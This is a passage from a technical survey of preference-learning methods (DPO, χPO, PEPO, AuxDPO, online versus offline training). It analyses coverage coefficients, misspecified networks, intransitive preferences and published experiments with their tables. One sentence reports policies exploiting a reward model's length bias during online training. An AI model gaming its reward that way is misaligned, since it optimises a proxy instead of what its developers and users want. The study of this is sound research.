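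It is also unclear how much of χPO's advantage comes from the χ² divergence. At the same β, χPO's policy stayed much closer to π_ref in KL, so part of the advantage may come simply from a stronger penalty. Comparing the methods when their policies have drifted equally far from π_ref would help separate the effect of the divergence from that of penalty strength. The theoretical link function also made training unstable, so the researchers searched over a family of modified links. In five of the six settings they chose z^{1/4} plus a multiple of log z, which penalises large ratios more than KL does and less than χ² does. With R = 1, β = 0.05 and the log term at full weight, this link allows a density ratio of about 16,000, compared with 18 for the link in the theorem. The results therefore support penalties stronger than KL more than they support χ² in particular.

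### A β sweep on audio settings

Some failures are easier to see when a task has a strict output format. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that control a loudspeaker's sound. For DPO, they built pairs of settings ranked by a map of which settings people like, based on about 90,000 user reactions. They also trained the models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In GRPO training, they gave every malformed answer the lowest possible score. The table shows how often the trained models produced a valid pair of numbers on an unfamiliar type of request.

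| β | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Stylianou and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to malformed answers that the loss does not discourage because they never appear in the training pairs. This is an example of the unseen-response problem, and the smaller model's results fit the explanation well. For the larger model, however, raising β from 0.5 to 1 reduced the share of valid answers from 69% to 10%, even though a higher β brings the target closer to π_ref.

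The row for β = 0 is hard to interpret. In the DPO loss, β multiplies the whole difference between the two responses, so at zero the loss is constant and the model learns nothing. The 0% may therefore be the score of an essentially untrained model. If so, DPO at larger β was teaching the format rather than failing to preserve it. The original models produced valid answers 54% and 100% of the time, but with a much more detailed prompt than the trained models received, so those figures don't show whether DPO taught the format.

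Besides fresh samples, GRPO had the advantage of an explicit penalty for bad formatting. In a further experiment, the researchers gave DPO some of the same information by including malformed answers among the dispreferred examples. They started from GRPO-trained models and used β = 1. Seven of the ten resulting models formatted answers at least as well as before. In the other three, the share of valid answers fell by 20 to 26 percentage points, so including examples of the failure in the data did not reliably prevent it.

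### When π_ref did not write the data

χPO measures uncertainty by distance from π_ref, which makes sense only if π_ref produced the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, criticise it on this ground and test it with three responses. The best response makes up 93% of the data. When π_ref matches the data, χPO does better than DPO. When π_ref gives the best response only 0.025% of the time, χPO fails, because it treats a response with plentiful evidence as if it were highly uncertain.

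More data would not have solved this. The best response has an average reward 0.5 above the others, and the experiment used β = 0.001. Even with those averages known exactly, the standard χPO formula assigns the best response a probability of only about 12%. At β = 0.0001 that probability is close to 1, so the failure depends on β as well as on the mismatch. A policy that always gives the best response has a coverage coefficient of about 1.08 relative to the data and 4,000 relative to π_ref. A developer who measured this policy's distance from π_ref would expect serious trouble, even though the data are nearly ideal for it.

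Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a method that estimates uncertainty when μ is unknown. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains a DPO-like model on each and favours responses to which all the models assign a reasonable probability. PEPO's guarantee depends on coverage of a single policy. However, the proof applies only to problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses.

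Another remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO that rewards the model for keeping the data's responses likely. Huang and colleagues prove that this fails on their four-response problem, because the extra term has the same value for both reward functions when y₁ and y₂ are missing. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a coverage guarantee for a method with such a term, but it assumes that any weighted average of two candidate reward functions is also a candidate, which is generally false for neural networks of a fixed size. In the paper's test against a GPT-4 model, DPO with only this pessimistic term had a length-corrected win rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.3% for plain DPO.

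Barla and colleagues compared PEPO, χPO and DPO with the supervised term on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. χPO's guarantee doesn't apply in this setting. Another language model judged each trained model against the model it was trained from, and the table shows the result at each method's best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
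|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χPO still improved both models substantially, so a mismatch between μ and π_ref need not be as damaging as in the three-response problem. PEPO's lead is harder to interpret because it combines several models when it generates text, which could help for reasons unrelated to coverage. There was also only one training run per method, and picking the best epoch hides any later collapse. *SquareχPO* (2025) keeps χPO's link function and adds protection against corrupted labels, along with a privacy guarantee for the people whose preferences are in the data.

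## Failures that good coverage does not prevent

The coverage guarantees described so far also assume that the network can represent the target policy and that a hidden reward for each response explains human preference comparisons. If either assumption fails, a developer could measure a small distance between the target policy and the offline data and still end up with a worse model.

### When the network cannot represent the target

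DPO's derivation lets the policy give any probability to any response. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one probability also changes others. The model is misspecified if no setting of the parameters makes the implicit reward match the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with unlimited comparisons, DPO chooses the implicit reward r̂ that minimises

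$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\hat r}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

Here n is the number of times the dataset compares y with y′, p* is the true chance that y wins, and p_r̂ is the chance implied by r̂. If the network can match every p*, the sum reaches zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which comparisons the network gets wrong.

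In one example, a prompt has three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with rewards 2, 3 and 1, so y₂ is the best. The reference policy gives each response with probability 1/3. The network has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Making y₁ more likely therefore always makes y₂ less likely.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. The true reward gap is 1 and the implicit gap is βθ, so DPO sets θ to 1/β. This is correct for y₁ and y₃, but it takes probability away from y₂. The published proof covers large β, but the implicit gaps in this example are exactly proportional to θ, so the same calculation works at β = 1:

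| Comparisons in the data | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Nearly all y₁ with y₃ | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| All pairs equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Nearly all y₁ with y₂ | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Nearly all y₂ with y₃ | 2% | 87% | 12% | 2.75 |

With the same network, reward and β, the trained policy can be better or worse than the reference, depending only on which pairs people compared. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would produce the policy with the highest J that this network can represent, which earns about 2.42.

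Song and colleagues' theorem that global coverage suffices for DPO doesn't rule out this failure, even though no policy here has a density ratio above 3. The theorem also assumes that the implicit reward has a small error ε on responses from π_ref, and in this example ε is at least 0.5 for every θ. The bound from their proof, C_glo√(2ε), is then at least 3, which is more than the whole range of rewards. Huang and colleagues likewise assume for χPO that the network can represent the policy that maximizes their objective.

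The example is weaker evidence against measuring distance than it appears, because the harmful dataset hardly contains y₂. If 98% of the pairs compare y₁ with y₃ and the other two kinds of pair make up 1% each, the target's coverage coefficient is 1.5 relative to π_ref but 44 relative to the responses in the dataset. A developer who measured distance from the dataset would have had a warning. When both responses in each pair are independent samples from π_ref, as in Song and colleagues' setting, all pairs are equally common and DPO improves the policy.

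Misspecification can do harm even when the data cover every response evenly. Suppose four responses, y₁ to y₄, have rewards 2, 8, 0 and 0, and π_ref is uniform, so no density ratio can exceed 4. Suppose also that the network can only change the probability of y₁, and the other three always stay equally likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y₁ almost always loses to y₂ but beats each of the others 88% of the time, so it wins 59% of its comparisons overall. DPO therefore raises its probability, to 92% at β = 0.1, and the average reward falls from 2.50 to 2.05. The best policy available almost never gives y₁ and has an average reward of 2.67.

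A developer needs to measure misfit here, which is the difference between the win rates that the implicit reward predicts and the actual win rates on held-out comparisons. With only one label per pair, the developer can't distinguish misfit from disagreement among labellers, so a larger reward model trained on the same data is a sensible baseline. The developer can also retrain with some kinds of pairs weighted more heavily and see how much the policy changes. Unlike measuring target distance, both checks require a training run.

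Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a remedy that adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. It restricts the offsets to changes in reward that would not alter the best policy the network can represent, at least near π_ref. In the three-response example, y₁ and y₂ must therefore have the same offset. The model can then fit all the comparisons exactly with θ = −0.5/β, whichever pair is most common.

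The original Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO training on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO training on the same data. AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trained, as one would expect if limited capacity causes the problem. But these scores don't measure how large the misfit was in any of the models.

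### Limits of the model and limits of the sample

RLHF has a separate reward model, so it has two places where a network might be too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, divide the gap between RLHF and DPO into a part that remains with unlimited data and exact optimisation, and a part that comes from having a finite sample. The part that remains depends on what each network can represent:

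| Reward model can represent r* | Policy network can represent π*_β | Result with unlimited data and good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the target |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the target, and RLHF may not |
| No | No | Either may do better, and online DPO can beat both |

Better coverage doesn't let a network represent a policy or reward that it couldn't represent before. Shi and colleagues prove that sampling new responses during training doesn't close the gap when the policy network is the only one that is too limited. In the four-response example, the policy produces y₂, y₃ and y₄ equally often at every stage, so new samples would compare y₁ with them in the same proportions as before, and DPO would make the same mistake. In another of their examples, with a uniform π_ref and a symmetric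 reward, DPO never moves away from π_ref. Gopalan and colleagues consider that reward degenerate.

The choice of data matters more when the policy and reward networks are both too limited to fit all the comparisons. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can then beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO if every reward function corresponds to exactly one policy. The networks can't fit every comparison, so it helps if more of the comparisons involve the current policy's responses. Even here, the benefit comes from how often each pair appears, which the coverage coefficient doesn't measure.

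Coverage affects the finite-sample part more directly. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which the true reward depends on only a few features, and RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn it. A simple reward does not always correspond to a simple policy. When a policy generates a response token by token, the target probability of the first token depends on an average of exp(r*/β) over all possible continuations, so it can involve many features that the reward doesn't use.

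In standard sparse regression, if only k of d features matter, the number of samples needed grows roughly with k log d for a method that can exploit this sparsity, and with d for one that can't. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is about 92 samples compared with 10,000, before constants. Shi and colleagues' finite-sample bound depends on feature coverage, so better data would reduce the error, but it would not give DPO the reward model's advantage in exploiting sparsity.

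A learning curve can help tell these problems apart. If DPO's error on held-out comparisons levels off well above the reward model's as the dataset grows, the policy network is probably too limited. If the error is still falling, more data or data with better coverage should help. Neither pattern shows how the model behaves on responses unlike those in the held-out set.

### When the target itself prefers the worse response

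Sometimes the target policy is more likely to give the response that people disliked. Taking the ratio of its probabilities for the two responses in a pair gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*_\beta(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO implicitly assumes the target policy prefers y_w to y_l for every pair in the data. The assumption fails when π_ref favours y_l too strongly for the reward gap to overcome. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the target prefers y_w unless π_ref makes y_l more than 148 times as likely as y_w. At β = 1, that threshold falls to 1.65. Raising β moves the target closer to π_ref and makes these failures more common, so a small distance can mean that training leaves the reference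 policy's preference for worse responses in place.

According to Yang and colleagues, this condition is often violated in practice. Counting the violations requires an estimate of the reward gap, and the count also depends on response length. If each token lowers the log probability by about 1, a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a log ratio near −50. At β = 0.1, it needs a reward advantage of 5 to offset this.

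Their conclusion that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives only if the condition holds for every pair seems too strong. The formula is true whether the left side is positive or negative, so with enough Bradley–Terry comparisons, good coverage and a flexible network, DPO reaches the same target as RLHF. If the reference log ratio is −8, the reward gap is 0.5 and β = 0.1, both methods end with a log ratio of −8 + 0.5/0.1 = −3, which makes y_l about 20 times as likely as y_w. When a pair fails the condition, the objective that both methods share may not be what the developer wants.

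Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck at policies that have moved towards y_w but still favour y_l, because the gradient weakens as the policy moves. The problem is worse for pairs where the initial policy favours y_l more strongly. Every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5 at the first step. At β = 0.1, a pair whose log ratio of y_w to y_l starts at −20 still has a weight of 0.12 when the two responses become equally likely, so training has slowed but not stopped. For a pair that starts at −100, the weight at that point is only 0.00005.

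Models can improve a great deal without ranking the recorded pairs correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that most leading preference-tuned models gave the preferred response the higher likelihood in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 13.5% to 25.1%. Their alternative, which adds a margin to the DPO loss to push the policy towards the preferred response, reached 26.6%. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, their method scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%.

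A developer can estimate the left side of the formula before training, using log probabilities from π_ref and scores from a reward model. The estimate is most informative for short responses, or for pairs of similar length. In safety training, for example, π_ref might be 1,000 times as likely to begin complying with a harmful request as to begin refusing. At β = 0.1, the target would then prefer refusal only if refusing earned at least 0.69 more reward than complying, a requirement the developer could not detect from a coverage coefficient near 1.

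### Preferences that no reward can explain

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses that tie have the same reward and must do equally well against any third response. Real preferences may not follow this rule, and people could even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If no reward fits the preferences, there may be no best response in the usual sense. Huang and colleagues instead look for a minimax winner, the policy whose win rate against its toughest opponent is as high as possible.

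They prove that covering this policy is not enough. Their proof uses one prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d. In the simplest version, π_ref gives a and b half the time each and never gives c or d. Responses a, b and c all tie with one another, and the learner knows that one of two descriptions of d is correct:

| Opponent of d | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| a | Tie | d always wins |
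| b | d always wins | Tie |
| c | c always wins | d always wins |

Always giving a is a minimax winner under the first description, and always giving b is one under the second. Each policy has a density ratio of only 2 relative to the data. But the data contain only ties between a and b, so the learner can't tell which description is correct, even with unlimited comparisons. If it chooses a and the second description is correct, it loses every comparison with d. The best hedge is to give b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each, and under either description some opponent beats this policy 62.5% of the time.

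In this example, a and b tie with each other but do differently against d, which the Bradley–Terry model rules out even though there is no strict cycle. When preferences come from a hidden reward, pessimism can guarantee a result nearly as good as that of any well-covered policy, but under general preferences a policy's quality also depends on opponents that the data may not contain.

The data therefore have to cover pairings. Huang and colleagues give a guarantee based on the unilateral concentrability coefficient, which is the largest value of

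$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{MW}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$$

over all prompts, responses and policies π, where π_MW is the minimax winner. In the four-response problem it is infinite. If π_ref instead spread its probability evenly over 100 responses and the winner always gave one of them, the winner's own coverage coefficient would be 100 and the unilateral coefficient 10,000.

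An iterative version of χPO has a less demanding proven guarantee. This version fits a model of the preferences and then improves the policy by playing it against itself. The guarantee requires only that, for any policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against it as the strongest opponent. Neither this condition nor the stricter one is easy to check for text, because both depend on preferences about responses that may be missing from the dataset. A developer can at least test whether a single reward per response predicts preferences by collecting comparisons among sets of three responses, including some from other models.

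## Experiments that vary the target or the data

A direct test of target distance keeps the loss fixed and moves either the best responses or the data. Two studies from 2024 did this, and their results seem to conflict. Tajwar and colleagues, who mainly moved the best responses, found that training depends more on fresh samples when the best responses are rare under π_ref, which supports target distance as a predictor. Tang and colleagues, who changed the source of the data, got better results from data close to the starting policy than from data close to a good final policy.

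### Moving the reward peak

Tajwar and colleagues describe a problem by how far the reward's peak lies from the responses π_ref usually gives and by how much the preference data overlap with π_ref. They define the first as a divergence between π_ref and exp(r*) and liken it to a concentrability coefficient. When the data come from π_ref, this divergence resembles target distance but leaves out β.

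Their simplest test is a bandit with ten-token responses and a vocabulary of 100 numbered tokens. Token a scores exp(−((a − c)/10)²), which peaks at a = c, and a response's reward is the average score of its tokens. π_ref is most likely to produce tokens around number 15. The researchers set c to either 20, which π_ref produces often, or 70, which is about eight times rarer by their formula for π_ref. If the ten tokens are independent, a response made up only of the best token is about a billion times rarer with c = 70 than with c = 20.

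The researchers trained policies on this problem with an online version of best-of-N, in which the policy draws ten responses to a prompt and learns to imitate the one with the highest reward. They kept the total number of samples fixed but varied how many the policy drew before each round of training. Large batches go stale because the policy keeps learning from responses that an older version of itself produced. Small, frequent batches worked better for both peaks, but stale data did much less harm when the peak was at 20.

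The policy had access to the true reward in this test. The coverage theorems bound the harm from wrong reward estimates, so they can't explain why stale data slowed learning. A more likely reason is that an older policy produces fewer of the good responses that the current policy needs to imitate.

Tajwar and colleagues then tested language models with artificial rewards based on length. In Min Length, shorter responses are better, so the best ones are very rare under π_ref. In Mode Length, the best responses have the dataset's average length, 203, which is typical of π_ref. Skew Length uses the same reward as Min Length but changes the data. The researchers cut 95% of the responses to a random, usually short length and left the other 5% as ordinary samples from the starting model.

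| | Data resemble π_ref's responses | Data differ from π_ref's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best responses are common under π_ref | Mode Length | Not tested |
| Best responses are rare under π_ref | Min Length | Skew Length |

Each task had a reward model fitted to comparisons and a policy trained against it with PPO. Each gradient step used 64 responses, but the policy generated them in batches of up to 256. In Min Length, smaller batches led to shorter responses in fewer steps. The advantage of small batches was larger in Skew Length, while batch size made almost no difference in Mode Length. Two other online methods gave similar results, apart from some unstable runs.

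One would expect this pattern if target distance determines how much a policy needs fresh samples. But all of these runs were online, and the oldest samples were only a few gradient steps out of date. With PPO, eight updates on each sample also worked about as well as one, probably because PPO ignores samples that have become too unlikely under the current policy. The comparison with fully offline training is a separate test, and its results are less clear.

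### Offline training on the same tasks

The table shows results at the end of training, with the reported spread, when the best responses were rare under π_ref. The bandit column gives average reward, where higher is better, and the other two give response length, where lower is better. Reward-weighted regression trains the policy to imitate its own samples, with more weight on those that score well.

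| Method | Bandit, peak at 70 | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
| Online DPO or IPO | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Online PPO | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| Online reward-weighted regression | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |

In Min Length, offline DPO reached the same solution as online DPO and did better than PPO, even though the target was very far from the data. It took 1.3 hours instead of 0.4, so the distant target slowed training but didn't make it fail. Generalisation is probably easy here because the reward depends only on length, which varies a lot in the data. A model that learns to prefer 150 tokens to 250 can also learn to prefer 1 to 50. The feature-based coverage coefficient would be small in this case, while one based on density ratios would be huge.

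In Skew Length, the data consist mostly of short responses, so they are closer to the target than in Min Length, but offline DPO did worse. It levelled off after 0.12 hours at an average length of 11.8. The spread is larger than the average, so this is weak evidence on its own. Still, Skew Length is the only one of these tasks where the data moved towards the target and away from π_ref, and the result is the opposite of what target distance would predict.

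Tajwar and colleagues also tested what offline DPO gains from its negative gradient, the part of the update that makes dispreferred responses less likely. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. DPO produced much shorter responses in Min Length and Skew Length, and the two methods were about equal in Mode Length. In the bandit, adding an explicit penalty on dispreferred responses to offline best-of-N closed much of its gap with IPO.

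Imitation falls short in Min Length because the reward keeps rising as responses get shorter. If the lengths in the data were spread evenly from 0 to 406, the shorter of two responses would average about 135, and a model that imitates the preferred responses would end up near that length. DPO can do better because it can go beyond the data, as in Song and colleagues' example with features.

Their theoretical explanation is that fresh samples and negative gradients both make training "mode-seeking", meaning that the policy commits quickly to a few good responses. They compare minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which is mode-seeking, with minimising KL(π* ‖ π), which is what imitation does. If each response has its own adjustable score, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the log probability of y by

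$$\eta\,\pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]\;\;\text{(mode-seeking)},\qquad \eta\,\big[\pi^*(y)-\pi(y)\big]\;\;\text{(imitation)}$$

plus a constant that is the same for every y. Their theorem lists cases in which the mode-seeking step moves probability faster, such as two responses that are equally likely now but not under the target.

A rare good response isn't one of those cases. Suppose there are only two responses, and the better one has probability 0.001 under the current policy and 0.9 under the target. The mode-seeking step raises its log odds by 0.018η and the imitation step by 1.8η, about 100 times as much, because the mode-seeking formula contains the factor π(y). Offline imitation loses this advantage if the dataset doesn't contain the response. The theory may explain how a policy concentrates on good responses it already gives fairly often,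 but it doesn't explain how training finds rare ones.

At larger scale, Tajwar and colleagues trained the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences with a reward model. Fresher samples again led to higher reward. Offline DPO also improved both this model and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained on UltraFeedback, more than supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses did. These experiments didn't vary the location of the reward peak. The researchers argue that it lies away from π_ref, because labellers are known to favour longer responses, but they did not measure how far.

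The study therefore covers two positions of the peak and, for one of them, two kinds of data. That is enough to show that position matters, but not to fit a curve that predicts the loss in quality at a given distance. The study leaves out the case where the best responses are common under π_ref but missing from the data. Testing it would have been useful, because a developer who reuses a public dataset with an already good model may well face this case.

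### Changing the data

Tang and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and looked for the cause of the gap between online and offline IPO. They used four datasets: Reddit summarization, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, a collection of side-by-side comparisons of chatbot answers.

Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judges with a "gold" model, a preference model with 11 billion parameters fitted to the original human labels, and used it to relabel all the pairs. They trained the offline policy directly on these pairs, and the online policy against a smaller proxy model fitted to them. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters. All the policies started from a model trained to imitate both the preferred and dispreferred responses in all four datasets, so π_ref roughly matched the data. They then used the gold model to compare each trained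 policy with a fixed baseline policy, which had been trained online against the gold model itself.

The online policies reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, with the largest gaps on summarization and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain these gaps, because the researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for offline IPO but only one configuration for the online version.

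In their most informative test, they saved all 128,000 pairs that the online policy generated (4,000 steps of 32 pairs) and used them as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run almost exactly, because the starting model and every update are the same. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again. The idea comes from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which a passive agent learns from an active agent's experience, so its own learning doesn't affect the data it gets.

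After shuffling, most of the online advantage disappeared, and the results were only slightly better than with ordinary offline training. The ordered and shuffled datasets contain the same pairs, so every coverage measure described so far gives the same value for both and could not have predicted the difference. The comparison with ordinary offline training is harder to interpret, because the gold model labelled the original pairs and the less accurate proxy labelled the shuffled ones. But the online policy learned from the same proxy labels, so label quality can't explain why shuffling made the results so much worse.

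As the researchers increased the amount of shuffling, performance stayed level at first and then dropped sharply. The data apparently need to come from a recent version of the policy, but not necessarily the current one.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training suffers because its data are mediocre. They generated new pairs with the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, even after 20,000 steps and a search over learning rates, which suggests that closeness to a good policy is not what makes data useful.

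Two further datasets helped show what was wrong. The table lists all four by the source of the two responses in each pair.

| Source of each pair | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original data, roughly two samples from π_ref | Good, and hard to beat |
| π_ref and the online policy after 800 steps | Good, better or worse than the original data depending on the task |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Poor |
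| Online policy after 4,000 steps, twice | Poor |

In both successful datasets, at least one response in each pair resembles the output of the starting policy. Two other explanations fit these results badly. One is that pairs are more useful when their responses differ more, but the pairs with one response from step 800 and one from step 4,000 should have large differences, and they didn't help. The other is that better responses make better data, but the datasets with the best responses did worst.

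The researchers judged closeness by where the responses came from and did not measure any KL divergence or density ratio. They also compared only three sources (π_ref and the online policy at two points in training), so this study has no predictive curve either.

### Where coverage explained more

Coverage explained the results better in three of Tang and colleagues' comparisons. On Chat Arena, training on the shuffled online data nearly matched the online result, so data order seems to have mattered much less there.

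The second involves a different loss, Best-of-2, which imitates the preferred response in each pair and ignores the other one. With this loss, training on shuffled online data matched online training over the range of KL the runs covered. On Chat Arena, even ordinary offline training was about as good as online training. This makes sense because imitation directly raises the probability of the responses in the data, whereas IPO controls only their ratios.

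The third is model size. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiments with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and, for each size, compared the 90th percentile of results across all runs. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank considerably on two of the three tasks. The gap for ordinary offline data shrank more slowly, and they could not tell whether it would close. A larger policy thus seems to depend less on the order of its data and relatively more on their coverage. The evidence is limited because the larger models also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps.

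Later work suggests that the gap between online and offline training persists at larger scale. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) found that online training beat offline training with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models when the same judge supplied the preferences for both methods. It adds that online training may lose this advantage when developers have only human labels, because they must then train a reward model first.

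### Later tests of fresh sampling

The most useful replication varies how often the policy generates new responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with checkable answers and on ordinary user requests scored by a reward model. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses in advance. In the other runs, they updated the response-generating model every s training steps. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 benchmark and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as judge.

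| New responses from the current model | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | – | 78.7% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Occasional resampling worked about as well as resampling at every step, which agrees with the results of light shuffling. *Humanline* (2025) reports that generating new responses every 32 steps worked best for online DPO. But when the prompts were user requests, Lanchantin and colleagues found resampling every 100 steps too unstable to use.

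The offline runs in this study used data from exactly the right starting policy and still fell well short, so closeness to the starting policy is not sufficient. For the maths problems, the distance to the target policy is a natural explanation. DPO needs one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, and the researchers skipped problems where all the sampled answers were right or all were wrong. A problem that the starting model almost never solves contributes nothing to an offline dataset, but can become usable in an online run once the model has improved.

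The AlpacaEval gap should be interpreted more cautiously. Lanchantin and colleagues observed that responses grew longer during online training as the model exploited the reward model's length bias. However, the benchmark corrects for length, and so did their checkpoint selection. In some runs they also updated π_ref along with the model, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the original policy.

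*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* controls for more of the differences between online and offline training by using the same optimiser (DPO), starting model, comparisons and settings for both on the Reddit summarization task. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and worst as a pair. The online version performed clearly better with the same number of gradient steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the number of samples doesn't explain it either.

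One of its experiments replaced the original comparisons, which came from a variety of models, with pairs sampled only from the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO from that model was then no better than offline DPO, but a round of online DPO starting from the offline-trained policy brought a further improvement. So when the data comes from the starting policy, offline training does as well as online training in the first round, and falls behind later only because its data doesn't change with the policy.

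*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) found a similar result outside language, using DPO to improve a protein structure model. It measured quality by TM-score, which rates the similarity between a predicted structure and the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. Each method could score a limited number of predictions. Offline DPO stayed at 0.55–0.57 whether it had 100 or 1,000 scored predictions from the same source, while online DPO started at about the same level and reached 0.708 with 1,000. The comparison used a single protein, and training settings also affected the results when more predictions were scored.

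### Closeness to the start and closeness to the target

In most of Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, the data came from the starting policy, π_ref. Moving the reward peak therefore moved the target away from both the starting policy and the data, so those experiments can't show which distance matters. Tang and colleagues separated the two distances by training offline on data from their final online policy. These data were probably close to the target but far from the starting policy, and the training went badly. Skew Length separates the distances in a similar way, and offline DPO again did worse with the data closer to the target.

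Tang and colleagues see the poor results with strong data as a failure of existing theory. If the data source μ can produce every response, the policy that minimises the offline IPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\mu\mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where p(y ≻ μ) is the chance that y beats a response from μ. They take this to mean that offline training should improve on μ. That reading seems too strong, since the formula ties the policy to π_ref and not to μ. If the online run had fully converged, its final policy would already satisfy this formula with itself as μ. Offline training on its responses should then reproduce that policy, assuming the same preference labels, rather than improve on it. But the offline policy was far worse than μ, so even this weaker prediction failed.

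They suggest that the theory fails because μ does not really cover all responses. To see how much damage this can do, suppose β = 0.1 and π_ref gives a weak response (reward 0) 98% of the time and two strong ones (rewards 1 and 0.8) 1% of the time each. The target gives a strong response 99.6% of the time. A good online policy might give each strong response about half the time and the weak one once in 100,000 samples. The table compares three ways to collect 1,000 pairs, assuming each response has its own score and DPO starts from π_ref.

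| Source of each pair | Target's C | π_ref's C | Strong responses after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the good policy | 3.1 | 96,000 | 3% |
| Two from π_ref | 78 | 1 | up to 99.6% |
| One from each | 3.1 | 2.0 | up to 99.6% |

The two middle columns give the coverage coefficients of the target and of π_ref relative to the data. When both responses come from the good policy, the dataset almost certainly lacks the weak response. DPO learns that one strong response is slightly better than the other, and the training loss reaches its minimum. But neither is compared with the weak response, so the policy still gives the weak response 97% of the time. This dataset is far better than the one from π_ref when judged by target distance alone.

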